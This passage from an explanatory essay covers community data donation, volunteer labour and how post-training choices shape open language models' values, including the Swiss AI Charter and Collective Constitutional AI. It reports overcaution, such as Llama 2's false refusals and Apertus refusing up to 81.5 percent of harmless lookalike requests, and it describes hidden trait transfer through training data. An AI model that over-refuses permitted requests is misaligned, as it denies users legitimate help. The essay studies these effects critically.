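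Bhasha Daan (Hindi for "language donation") requires much less of participants. It is part of Bhashini, the Indian government's programme for translation and speech technology. Volunteers can use its website to read sentences aloud, type out recordings, translate text, label pictures and check other people's contributions. The programme supplies the material, so contributors have little influence over the subjects the data covers. Aya's Telugu volunteers could add poetry because they wrote their own examples, while someone reading a supplied sentence aloud adds only a voice and an accent.

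### Lumo users can send feedback to the Apertus team

On 17 September 2026, the Apertus team announced an agreement with Proton, a Swiss company specialising in privacy-focused services. Anchisi (2026) explains in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that Proton made Apertus 1.5 an option in its assistant, Lumo, which has tens of millions of users. Users' conversations stay encrypted, but they can choose to give anonymised feedback on Apertus's answers, which Proton can share with the researchers.

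The researchers have good reason to want this, because large AI companies learn from millions of users, while universities usually have no comparable source of feedback. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, called the agreement a game changer.

Users choose whether to send feedback but have no evident say in how the team uses it. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) likewise describes voluntary feedback that the researchers will use to develop the model, and mentions no vote or committee for users. If thousands of people complain that Apertus refuses reasonable medical questions, the team can loosen its rules, keep them or decide that the complaints are unrepresentative. The team would probably take such complaints seriously, but the published arrangement doesn't oblige it to respond.

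Lumo users who volunteer feedback are donating data. This could become consultation if the team asked them specific questions, such as how Apertus should handle disputed political claims, and published a summary of the answers with its decision. The sample would still be skewed, because people who choose a privacy-focused assistant and then volunteer feedback may differ from other Apertus users.

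Anonymity protects users, but it may make their feedback hard to find and delete if they change their minds. The team has also committed to publishing training data, so if it trains on the feedback, it will have to decide whether to release material from people who may have chosen Lumo for its privacy.

### Te Hiku Media's licence lets a community refuse

Te Hiku Media is a charitable Māori media organisation in New Zealand that also builds speech technology. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how Māori speakers recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018. That was enough data to build tools such as speech recognition, and the community had to take deliberate steps to keep companies from getting it.

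Te Hiku protects its data and tools with a family of terms called the Kaitiakitanga License. A *kaitiaki* is roughly a guardian. In the version for Rongo, its pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media argues that many indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from publicly accessible tools and data, so opening everything up would benefit outsiders most and expose Māori to a digital form of colonisation.

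Rongo processes recordings on the user's device and collects them only if the user chooses to share them. Users who share recordings make Te Hiku the guardian of those recordings and of related information, such as pronunciation scores. In return, Te Hiku promises to use them only for purposes that fit Māori values and help revitalise, preserve and promote the language. It may use them to improve its own services and models, and for Māori-led research on pronunciation.

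The terms for other Te Hiku tools are stricter about outside use. According to Te Hiku Media, the licence for its Kaituhi tool forbids people from using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. People who upload data remain the guardians of that data. Outside developers must sign a binding agreement to use Papa Reo, the service that supplies Rongo's speech technology. The agreement forbids surveillance, tracking and the mining of Māori data.

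Through Te Hiku, the community can therefore refuse a company that wants its recordings and stop people from using its tools to build a rival collection. Aya's volunteers gave up this kind of binding control when the organisers released the dataset. But Te Hiku holds the power, and individual speakers have to trust it to represent them. Rongo's licence gives them no vote on particular uses, and Te Hiku describes the licence as a living document that will change.

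Researchers who consulted Te Hiku put their own speech and text data under its licence, according to *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022). Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes a government lab that uses the licence by default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. But the licence can't protect everything, because a company that trains on Māori broadcasts it finds elsewhere online hasn't agreed to Te Hiku's terms.

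### Is volunteering just unpaid labour?

Critics argue that many AI projects describe ordinary data work in flattering terms. In an essay for the Technical University of Munich, Sharvari Bondre uses the term "participant washing" for cases where an organisation presents labelling or content moderation as community engagement but relies on badly paid workers and gives them no power. Bondre considers participation meaningful only if communities can change a project fundamentally or stop it.

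Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, illustrate the concern with an invented activist in Vietnam, Thuy, who helps a company label photographs of Vietnamese cultural objects. The company pays her once and keeps control of the data and the model. The company can then charge Thuy's neighbours for the improved product, and textbook publishers can use the product's pictures instead of paying Vietnamese people for advice. Dalal and colleagues don't oppose community involvement, but they want companies to be clearer about who will benefit.

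In a survey of people who build language datasets, described in *Building Better* (2024), more than 67 percent of respondents said they had at least once not received proper credit for their work. Some had joined online communities after hearing that membership was prestigious and would look good on a CV. *Building Better* concludes that some junior researchers were "clearly exploited". Aya and Masakhane avoided part of this problem by naming community members as authors on their papers.

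Paying volunteers can drive away careful contributors. *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (2022) describes a project that began paying for each translated sentence in its work on Gondi, an Indian language. Some devoted members spent more than ten minutes on a sentence and asked their neighbours for the right word. When they saw others earn more for quick, inaccurate translations, they stopped supporting the work. The project threw out nearly 12,000 sentences and returned to unpaid contributions.

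The main fault may have been rewarding speed without enough checks. *ELR-1000* (2025) describes a project that paid rural Indian women $8.68 for each traditional recipe they recorded in their own language, but only after a local coordinator had approved it. *Vavanagi* (2026) reports that among Hula speakers in Papua New Guinea, better-off members in the cities contribute to a prize pool for villagers who do most of the translation. Administrators of the community's own WhatsApp language group review the work.

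Paying contributors is separate from giving them power over decisions. The Indian women received money, but that alone gave them no control over how their recipes were later used. Te Hiku's recording volunteers had an organisation that could refuse outsiders, whether or not anyone had paid them. Paying volunteers fairly would address the complaint that Aya or Bielik relied on free labour, but not the complaint that volunteers couldn't decide which languages or thresholds the developers used.

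### When getting a language represented is the aim

Many contributors would reject the idea that they were doing unpaid work for someone else. Singh and colleagues write that community, identity and social justice motivated Aya's volunteers, not money. Some wrote examples with their grandparents. The Malagasy ambassador planned to use the dataset to build voice apps for people who can't read. One of Aya's organisers told Linåker and colleagues that speakers of neglected languages were especially keen to help because they knew earlier models had left them out.

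These accounts come mostly from organisers, and people who felt used may have left. But the reply is still strong, because someone who wants chatbots to handle Telugu poetry well may not mind if a company also profits, as long as the chatbots improve at it.

By that standard, a scheme should make it likely that a model will learn from the contributions and that contributors will be able to use that model. Bielik Guard does fairly well, because the ratings went into classifiers that anyone can download. Masakhane's members can build models themselves. Aya's open licence lets other developers use the Wolof examples, but the volunteers had no guarantee that Aya's own model would be trained on them. The organisers could have offered one by promising to include every language that reached a certain number of examples, or by telling volunteers at the start which languages the model couldn't support.

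The critics judge a scheme by whether contributors can still refuse a use of their data after handing it over. Of these schemes, Te Hiku's comes closest to meeting that standard, but its control can also limit how well Māori is represented in other models' training data. Developers of a fully open model couldn't include Te Hiku's recordings without its agreement, and publishing them as training data would defeat the purpose of the licence. General-purpose models may therefore be worse at Māori than they could be.

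Māori speakers who want every assistant to understand their language could reasonably prefer Aya's terms, while those who fear that companies will sell the language back to them could reasonably prefer Te Hiku's. A scheme could let people choose between the two for each recording they share, but a small language might then have too little data under either.

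## Who sets the rules for safety tuning

Volunteers rated thousands of texts for Bielik Guard, but its developers had already chosen the categories. Developers often divide the work of safety tuning in the same way. To train a model to follow a rule about what to refuse, someone has to turn the rule into training examples and scores. Each step involves further choices, and developers now leave some of them to other companies' models.

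### From a written rule to trained behaviour

Suppose a developer wants its assistant to warn people which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, but not to explain how to produce a toxic gas. Training a model to do this usually takes five steps.

| Step | What the developer does | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Written guidelines | Describes harmful requests and good answers | Someone draws the line between a warning and a recipe |
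| Example answers | Trains the model to imitate answers to sample requests | The writer, a person or another model, decides how much to explain |
| Preference data | Collects pairs of answers and marks one as better | Annotators, or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers), handle cases the guidelines didn't foresee |
| Reward model | Trains a second model to predict those choices and score any answer | Engineers decide how to combine competing aims, such as safety and helpfulness |
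| Optimisation | Adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely | Engineers decide how far to push it and which version to keep |

Linåker and colleagues describe human annotators as an optional part of post-training, so people don't have to do the judging.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard mathematics of reward models. A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and estimates the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance. If 60 percent of annotators prefer a refusal to a cautious explanation, the scores that best fit their choices put the refusal about 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 60/40.

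Optimisation then maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with the size of the penalty set by a number called β. At the exact optimum, the odds of a refusal are the starting odds multiplied by e^(0.41/β). If the model started out refusing half the time, it would refuse 60 percent of the time with a β of 1, in line with the annotators, and about 98 percent of the time with a β of 0.1.

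Training usually stops short of that optimum, but a narrow majority among annotators can still produce almost uniform behaviour in the assistant. Engineers typically choose β from test scores, without asking the annotators how much weight the minority should have. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, but they still have to choose the pairs and β.

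### BLOOM left refusals to the people who used it

BigScience fine-tuned BLOOM on many tasks, such as translation and question answering, each phrased as an instruction. The resulting version, BLOOMZ, learned to follow instructions but had no comparable training in when to refuse them, so anyone who built a chatbot on it had to decide which requests the chatbot should refuse and then add filters or further training.

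BigScience's paper *BLOOM* (2024) argues that developers' choices shape people's lives much as regulations do, but without the same consultation. When developers pursue their own definitions of performance, their values take priority over those of users. The paper cites a block list that was meant to remove pornography from a corpus but also removed LGBTQ+ text and African American English. A crude refusal rule could do similar harm, for example by treating a question about gay sexual health as obscene.

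The project relied on its ethical charter and a Responsible AI License, which restricts harmful uses, rather than training the model to refuse. Both documents put the responsibility on people.

This defence is reasonable for disputed values, but much weaker for requests that almost everyone would want a model to refuse, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. The lack of refusal training also didn't make BLOOM neutral, because its answers still reflected its corpus and the datasets behind its practice tasks. It mainly gave power to people who could afford to tune the model, while the users of their chatbots had no more say than before. BLOOM also came out four months before ChatGPT, when refusal training was less common, so its absence may owe as much to timing as to principle.

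Some recent models, such as Ai2's small Olmicro models, are base models, so anyone who turns one into an assistant has to decide which requests it should refuse.

### Ai2 chose the categories and other companies' models wrote answers

Ai2 published Tülu 3, an open recipe for post-training, in 2024. Ai2 first applied the recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and later reused much of it for OLMo. About 12 percent of the prompts in the recipe's first training stage (about 111,000 of 939,000) concern safety or other requests that a model shouldn't simply go along with.

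Ai2's researchers wrote the categories for CoCoNot, one part of the safety-tuning material, in an earlier paper led by Faeze Brahman, a core contributor to Tülu 3. The categories cover unsafe requests, incomplete requests, requests the model can't carry out, questions with no settled answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. The last two go beyond safety. For example, someone had to decide that an assistant shouldn't talk as if it had a personal opinion on abortion.

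Two larger collections, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, supplied 50,000 prompts each. They pair harmful requests with harmless ones, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse anything that sounds alarming. *WildGuard* (2024) describes four sources for the 86,759 training items in WildGuardMix: synthetic direct requests, synthetic adversarial prompts, real conversations with chatbots, and material written by annotators.

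Lambert and colleagues generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it. Otherwise, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a new one, as they did for WildGuardMix. Ai2 therefore decided which kinds of request needed special treatment, but an OpenAI model wrote many of the refusals.

GPT-4o also judged the preference data. For each prompt, the team collected four answers from different models, and GPT-4o rated each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team averaged the ratings, marked the highest-rated answer as preferred and picked a lower-rated one at random as the rejected answer.

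None of the four ratings measures harm. Suppose GPT-4o gave a refusal 2 for helpfulness, 1 for instruction-following and 5 for each of the others. The refusal would average 3.25 and lose to a harmful answer that averaged 4. GPT-4o might mark the harmful answer down anyway, but it would then be applying OpenAI's idea of harm, because Ai2's instructions don't cover it.

The test results fit this concern. Ai2's safety score averages six tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, two of which also check that it answers harmless ones. The score fell from 93.1 before preference tuning to 87.2 after it for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 94.4 to 89.0 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Lambert and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. Both models still scored well above Meta's own versions of Llama 3.1.

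The team also compared five judges, three from OpenAI and two from Meta, on the same 10,000 prompts. The resulting models all had safety scores between 61.6 and 62.8. The team chose GPT-4o because it was slightly ahead overall, convenient, cheap and fast. The choice among these five judges seems to have made little difference to refusals. But the tests mostly cover clearly harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, so they don't measure whether the judges would favour different answers on immigration or abortion.

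### Olmo 3 brought in DeepSeek and Qwen

For Olmo 3, Ai2 reused the safety prompts from Tülu 3 but changed some of the models that answered them. Olmo 3 includes Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. According to the Olmo 3 technical report, the reasoning and answers for the Think models' safety prompts came from R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For the Instruct models, Ai2 replaced answers from older OpenAI models with ones from GPT-4.1.

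In the preference stage, Ai2 paired an answer from Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with one from a version about fifty times smaller. It always marked the larger model's answer as better, without comparing the two. That label is likely to be right for a mathematics problem, but on a disputed request it makes Alibaba's larger model the standard for when to refuse. For the Instruct models, Ai2 added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

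Qwen3 32B also acted as the judge in the final stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. In its published instructions, Ai2 asks the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and an appropriate level of detail, but doesn't mention harm.

This stage can change a model's refusals without anyone changing a rule. Ai2 first trained Olmo 3 Think 32B for 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 for version 3.1. The model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the training data had no separate safety category. Ai2's report doesn't explain the increase. Some safety prompts may have been among the 7,129 that Ai2 took from the Tülu 3 mix, or the judge may have rewarded careful answers to ordinary questions.

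Ai2's staff still made the final choice between finished versions, using average scores, the length of answers and "vibe tests", in which they asked each version their own questions. In one case, they accepted lower mathematics scores at the preference stage because a model that gave shorter, more direct answers did better in these tests.

### What outsiders can do with the published data

Anyone can look up the training examples for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, count the refusals and see how they are worded. When Lambert and colleagues trained the smaller Tülu 3 model without the safety data, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7 while most other skills stayed about the same, so an outsider could probably replace the refusal rules without rebuilding the rest of the training data.

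A university group can afford this kind of tuning. The first stage of post-training for the smaller Tülu 3 model took six hours on 32 processors, and preference tuning took another ten hours on eight.

Other researchers have already done this kind of work with Olmo 3's data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment on how text about AI affects a model's later behaviour. The researchers repeated Ai2's example-answer stage with 2.1 million examples and its preference stage with 150,000 pairs, but left out reinforcement learning.

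*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) changed the safety rules by editing Ai2's general instruction data. It removed everything derived from WildGuardMix and every answer that opened with a refusal, then added its own safety data. The researchers found that short requests, such as "Write..." followed by a task, appeared in their safety data almost only with refusals. A model could learn from this to refuse short requests in general, a rule nobody had chosen, so they added harmless requests with the same form.

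Outsiders can see that GPT-4o rated an answer 4 out of 5 for honesty, but not how OpenAI trained it to reach that judgement.

### How Meta's instructions for Llama changed

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it published a fairly detailed account of its instructions to annotators. The instructions covered three kinds of risk: criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Meta told annotators that a good answer would deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and then give more information if possible.

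For Llama 2, Meta selected annotators who agreed with its standards. Applicants took a test of 42 questions, some on sensitive topics, and had to match Meta's criteria on 80 percent of the answers. In another test, they had to agree with the preferences of Meta's own team on more than 26 of 31 questions. This selection makes ratings more consistent, but the million or more comparisons Meta collected can't be used to measure what people in general want from a chatbot.

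Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the safety score if a prompt was tagged as risky or if an answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The engineers who set that threshold decided how to balance helpfulness and safety across the whole model.

Llama 2 gained a reputation for refusing harmless requests that contained alarming words. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta reported both harmful answers and false refusals, and described training on borderline prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. Annotators could also edit the answer they preferred, and Meta ranked the edited version above both originals. Editing gave annotators more influence over wording, but Meta still decided which requests counted as borderline.

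In a blog post announcing Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, Meta wrote that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the training data available on the internet. Its stated goal was for Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue without favouring either. The post didn't mention any outside body that had approved this goal.

Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and that it refused one side but not the other in fewer than 1 percent of cases. It also said that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

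These figures support the claim that Llama 4 refuses less. They are much weaker evidence that it is balanced, because Meta didn't publish the questions or explain how it identified a strong lean. Someone also had to decide which topics counted as debated. Presenting two sides is fair on tax rates but misleading on whether vaccines cause autism.

The announcement came more than three months before President Trump's order on ideological neutrality, so the order can't have prompted it. In August 2025, as part of a lawsuit settlement, Meta took on Robby Starbuck as an outside adviser on political bias in its AI. Starbuck, a conservative activist, had sued the company over false statements its chatbot made about him. His role was only advisory, and most people who object to Llama's answers have no lawsuit through which to get even that.

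### One political question, three approaches

Suppose a user asks, "Should my country bring back the death penalty?" The answers described here are expectations based on each model's training, not recorded outputs.

BLOOMZ would probably give a very short answer to a contested question, perhaps only "yes" or "no", because many of its training tasks called for short answers. It wasn't specifically trained to recognise contested questions, so its answer might change if the user reworded the question or asked it in another language.

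An Olmo 3 Instruct model would be more likely to set out the main arguments and add that it has no opinion of its own. The CoCoNot categories include questions with no settled answer and requests for a model's personal views. Preference tuning would then push the answer towards what Qwen3 32B or GPT-4.1 favoured.

Llama 4 should also present both sides, so its answer could look much like Olmo's. The two are more likely to differ if the user asks for a speech in favour of the death penalty and then one against it. Meta measured whether Llama refused one side more often than the other, so Llama 4 should write both. Ai2 doesn't list equal treatment of political positions among its refusal categories, so Olmo's response would depend on its training examples. BLOOMZ would attempt either speech, but probably wouldn't write it very well.

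Presenting both sides is also a choice that suits some countries better than others. In the United States, both positions on the death penalty are part of mainstream politics. The European Union requires its members to have abolished it, and many Europeans see abolition as a settled question of human rights. They might reasonably object to an answer that treats the two positions as equal.

A user who thinks a model's answer is unfair has different options depending on the model. With Olmo, the user can look for the training examples that caused it, change them and train another version. With Llama, the user can retrain the weights but can't see the original examples. With BLOOM, there is no refusal policy to correct, so the user has to write one.

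### Values inherited from other models

A project that trains on another model's answers adopts some of the choices that model's developer made. A refusal written by GPT-4o reflects OpenAI's policy on what to refuse and how to word refusals. Similarly, preference pairs in which Qwen's answer is always the preferred one reflect the policy of Qwen's developer.

Data filters can also shape a model's values. Olmo's training data includes prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Ai2 removed conversations tagged as unsafe, and the filtering step that did this cut one batch of about 75,000 by 48 percent. WildChat's tags come from automated tools, including OpenAI's moderation system, so an OpenAI product helped determine which conversations Olmo could learn from.

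Ai2 knew that it might be importing other developers' choices. It removed training examples that mentioned other model developers, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values" in their reasoning. This was sensible because DeepSeek and Alibaba have to follow Chinese rules on what their public chatbots say. But Ai2 lists no filter for American political values, although OpenAI's models wrote or judged much of the data. Ai2's report explains how the filter counts Chinese characters but doesn't define "Chinese political values", so readers have to look for a definition in the published filter scripts.

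The report mentions filtering the preference pairs used to train the Think models only for topic and for references to other models' identities, so a political view in one of the preferred answers that Qwen wrote might have got through.

Ai2's test scores roughly indicate how much the source of the answers matters. After the example-answer stage, Olmo 3 Think 7B scored 65.8 for safety, and the Instruct model of the same size scored 89.5. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 64.8 for Think and 92.1 for Instruct. Both versions used prompts from the same three safety collections, but DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers for Think, while the Instruct answers appear to have come mainly from OpenAI's models. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers scored 63.6, close to Olmo 3 Think.

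This doesn't prove inheritance, because the Think models also learned to reason at length and were trained on a different mix of other data. A proper test would change only the model that wrote the answers.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls and had it produce lists containing only numbers, then trained a second model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models.

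This is fairly reassuring for Olmo, because Ai2 trained its own base models and can focus on filtering the visible content of the answers. The risk is greater for a project that starts from Qwen's weights and also trains on Qwen's answers, because Qwen's political preferences might carry over even if the project removed every political statement from those answers.

Using the model's own answers is one way to reduce this dependence. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the researchers generated several answers to each safety prompt with the model they were training. For harmful requests, they paired one of its refusals with one of its unsafe answers and trained it to prefer the refusal. They still used Gemma 4, a Google model, to write the short harmless requests.

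## Public input on a model's values

Ai2 and Meta set their models' values through refusal categories, annotator instructions and other models' judgements, and put none of these to a public vote. The Apertus team wrote down its principles and asked Swiss residents whether they agreed. Written principles let outsiders decide questions about values, because they can accept, reject or rewrite a sentence without knowing how to train a model. Their influence depends on whether anyone changes the text in response and how closely the finished model follows it.

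### The Swiss AI Charter

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team wanted its own principles because ready-made preference data doesn't reflect the values of a particular population, and what people want from a chatbot varies between countries. The team wrote a charter that draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. Version 1.0, dated August 2025, has 11 articles with 68 numbered clauses in a little over two pages.

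Many of the clauses would suit almost any assistant, such as those requiring the model to put accuracy above style, refuse to help with violence and make clear that it isn't human. Others express a political position. Under Article 7, the model should prefer local and decentralised solutions and encourage steady steps over abrupt change. Many Swiss people would recognise their own political system in this, but a voter who wants a radical break with current policy could reasonably object to a chatbot that favours gradual change.

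The articles can also conflict. Under Article 4, the model must refuse dangerous requests even if they sound legitimate, while under Article 8 it should avoid paternalism. Under Article 5, the model should handle such cases by choosing the least invasive option that still works, avoiding established harms before pursuing uncertain benefits, and explaining what it gave up. Applying these rules still requires someone to judge when a harm is established.

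### The survey of Swiss residents

The team recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Respondents read the full text of each article and answered how far AI chatbots should follow it. These are the results for the two articles with the strongest support and the three with the weakest, in percent:

| Article | Always | Usually | Neutral or unsure | Usually not or never |
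|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | 91.3 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning standards | 87.1 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Professional competence boundaries | 61.8 | 26.3 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Collective decision-making | 61.0 | 26.5 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Long-term orientation and sustainability | 59.5 | 26.5 | 9.7 | 4.3 |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3 percent, excluding neutral answers, but their figures for the 11 articles average 96.4 percent. With neutral answers included, 90.8 percent of answers were favourable.

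The stated sample size doesn't fit the percentages either. The team says it calculated the results from the roughly 88 percent of respondents who passed an attention check. If 163 people took the survey, about 143 passed, and each person's answer would count for 0.7 percent. But the smallest share in the results is 0.5 percent, which fits one answer in about 185. Since 163 is 88 percent of 185, most likely 185 people took the survey, 163 passed the check, and the published percentages include everyone. The error would hardly change the overall results, but some of the answers may have come from people who weren't reading the articles.

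### What the survey couldn't reveal

Respondents saw only one charter, so the survey shows that residents found the team's principles acceptable, but not whether they would have chosen them over others. A version that put individual freedom ahead of consensus might have scored just as well.

The survey also didn't ask about hard trade-offs. Suppose a healthy adult asks the model how to fast for ten days. Refusing fits Article 4 and helping fits Article 8, so a respondent who answered "always" to both has given the team no guidance on this request. The team could have shown people two possible answers and asked which one the model should give.

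Each article also combined several claims. The article on collective decision-making has eight clauses, so someone who wanted neutral information about politics but disliked the preference for gradual change had to give one answer to both.

In a second task, respondents ranked the 11 articles by importance and put the one on knowledge and reasoning well ahead of the rest. Preventing harm and keeping humans in control also ranked high. Collective decision-making, probably the most recognisably Swiss article, ranked among the lowest, along with long-term thinking and resolving conflicts between values. The team could have used this ranking to tell the model which principles should take priority when they conflict, but its published instructions for scoring answers contain the full charter without the residents' ranking.

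The survey was a consultation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues treat its results as confirmation that the charter captures shared Swiss values, and they don't report rewriting any clause in response.

### How the charter became training scores

In safety tuning for the first Apertus models, the team applied the charter only to prompts it treated as controversial, which were 72,698 of 453,235, or 16 percent. The team used Qwen3-32B, the Alibaba model that Ai2 also used as a judge, to pick controversial prompts from an existing collection, and added others from datasets chosen for their subject matter.

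To test this sorting, volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL supplied 800 labels, and the best combination of model and instructions matched them 73 percent of the time. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52 percent of the items, so part of the error reflects how unclear the category is. If Qwen missed a controversial prompt, the charter that residents had approved played no part in scoring the answers. The team scored them with a ready-made reward model that another group had trained on 26 million preference pairs.

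Several Qwen and Llama models wrote answers to the controversial prompts, often while playing an invented person with a particular background and outlook. Apertus added ten of its own. Qwen3-32B then received the charter, the question and one answer, with an instruction to rate the answer from 1 to 9.

The team scored each answer by averaging the ratings from 1 to 9, weighted by the probability Qwen assigned to each, rather than using only the most likely rating. If Qwen assigned a 20 percent probability to 6, 50 percent to 7 and 30 percent to 8, the score was 7.1. Qwen also compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them.

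Training used each answer's rank among Apertus's own ten answers instead of its raw score. An answer that equalled or beat eight of the ten received a reward of 0.8. This pushes the model towards better answers than it usually gives, but it sets no minimum standard. If all ten answers followed the charter badly, a slightly better one would still earn the full reward.

The team numbered the charter's clauses so that the judge, Qwen, could base its ratings on specific ones. But the team also instructed Qwen not to think or explain, and to reply with only a numerical rating. A resident who objects to the charter's preference for gradual change can read that clause, but has no record of how often it lowered an answer's score.

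To check the judge, the team had Qwen write progressively worse versions of good answers, adding mistakes such as wrong facts, typing errors and faulty logic, and tested whether the scores fell. This shows that the judge can detect a bad answer, but not that it assesses neutrality or respect as Swiss residents do. Having the survey's respondents rate some of the same answers would have tested that directly.

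In slides for a talk in May, Schlag (2026) stated that the team trains Apertus's behaviour "without direct human feedback" and uses a variety of open-weight models to judge answers against the charter. For the first version, the technical report names only one model as the charter's judge, Qwen3-32B, which a Chinese company developed. Swiss researchers wrote the charter's principles and residents endorsed them, but Qwen3-32B's judgments determined how the principles applied in each case.

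### The charter in Apertus 1.5

The team changed its method for version 1.5. In a new final stage, a later Qwen model reads an answer alongside the charter and writes comments on how to improve the answer. The training then shifts Apertus towards the answer it would be more likely to give if it were shown those comments. The stage used 8,354 prompts about safety and took two hours on 128 processors.

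Xu and colleagues describe two decisions in which the team weighed how well the model followed the charter against its other abilities. The first was which model should write the comments on Apertus's answers. Apertus followed the charter better when trained on its own comments, with a win rate of 73.2 percent, compared with 67.4 percent when trained on Qwen's. But it lost about 3 percent on mathematics, so the team chose Qwen.

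They also left the charter stage out of the larger, 70-billion-parameter model because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. After the release, they traced the problem to an inconsistent software setting. With the setting fixed, the stage raised the charter score by 2.4 percent and lowered chat performance by 1.2 percent. Residents had said almost unanimously that chatbots should follow these principles, but nobody had asked them how much mathematical ability they would give up in exchange.

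The charter score may be a poor measure of Swiss values. Before the charter stage, the team trained both models on general preferences, scoring answers for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness without showing the judge the charter. This raised the charter score by 22.5 points for the smaller model and 21.3 for the larger one. Some gain is unsurprising, since the charter calls for helpful and accurate answers. But because the score rose this much without the charter, it can't be used to tell whether a model has learned the more distinctive articles on consensus or local decision-making.

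Preference training also made both models much more cautious. On a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the smaller model's refusals rose from 3.6 to 81.5 percent between the end of the example-answer stage and the end of post-training, and the larger model's rose from 2.9 to 67.6 percent. Xu and colleagues warn that some of these requests really should be refused. They also attribute most of the increase to preference training, so the charter stage wasn't the main cause. Still, refusing this often is hard to reconcile with the charter's warning against paternalism, and the survey doesn't show whether residents would accept it to prevent harm.

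### Has the promised revision happened?

In 2025, the Swiss AI Initiative said it planned to open the charter to a "democratized process" with broad participation from institutions, communities and others. The charter's preamble also promises "participatory refinement". Such a process could have given the public a binding say over the text.

No public revision of the charter appears to have taken place by the end of November 2026. The charter is now called the Apertus Charter, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), a release announcement from Public AI, the organisation that offers the model internationally. Xu and colleagues refer to it as the charter introduced with the first models and describe no public revision. On 20 November, the latest news on the Swiss AI Initiative's front page covered the new release, a summit for model builders and ways to run Apertus, but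 did not mention a consultation on the charter.

The team has other contact with outsiders, including voluntary feedback from users of the Lumo assistant. But commenting on an answer is not the same as proposing a change to a rule. Someone who complains that Apertus refused a medical question can't tell whether the refusal came from Article 6, the judge's interpretation of it, or a training stage that didn't use the charter.

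The team published the charter and the training recipe, so an organisation that rejects a clause can edit it and train its own version of the model, but this doesn't change the official charter.

### Collective Constitutional AI let people propose principles

In 2023, Anthropic had already given the public more control over a constitution in an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 American adults, recruited to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, voted on short statements about how an AI should behave. They used Polis, a website for collecting opinions, where they could agree, disagree or pass on each statement and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

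Polis grouped participants by how they voted. The organisers kept statements with support across the groups, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for training. They also removed some submissions as irrelevant, hateful or technically unworkable. Participants had far more influence over the text than the Swiss respondents did, but the organisers still set the threshold for support and did the editing.

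Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Collective Constitutional AI*. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained a small Claude model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics and had similar political leanings, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability.

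This is good evidence that public input can measurably change a model without making it less capable. But choosing statements with broad support avoids the hardest questions. Participants disagreed over whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, so the constitution included neither principle. The model still has to answer questions about taxes or vaccine mandates, and without a rule, its answers depend on its other training.

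The experiment had a small lasting effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024, the company said it had added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The 1,000 participants gained no right to be consulted again. Anthropic's current constitution is mainly the work of Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company. Beltoft and colleagues compare it with the company's 2023 text, which drew on outside sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They are troubled that the new text relies on its own arguments, which they think weakens the connection between its values and Claude's users. That criticism is too harsh on one point, since a reader can dispute an argument more easily than an unexplained extract from another document.

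### Meta's forums and preference dataset

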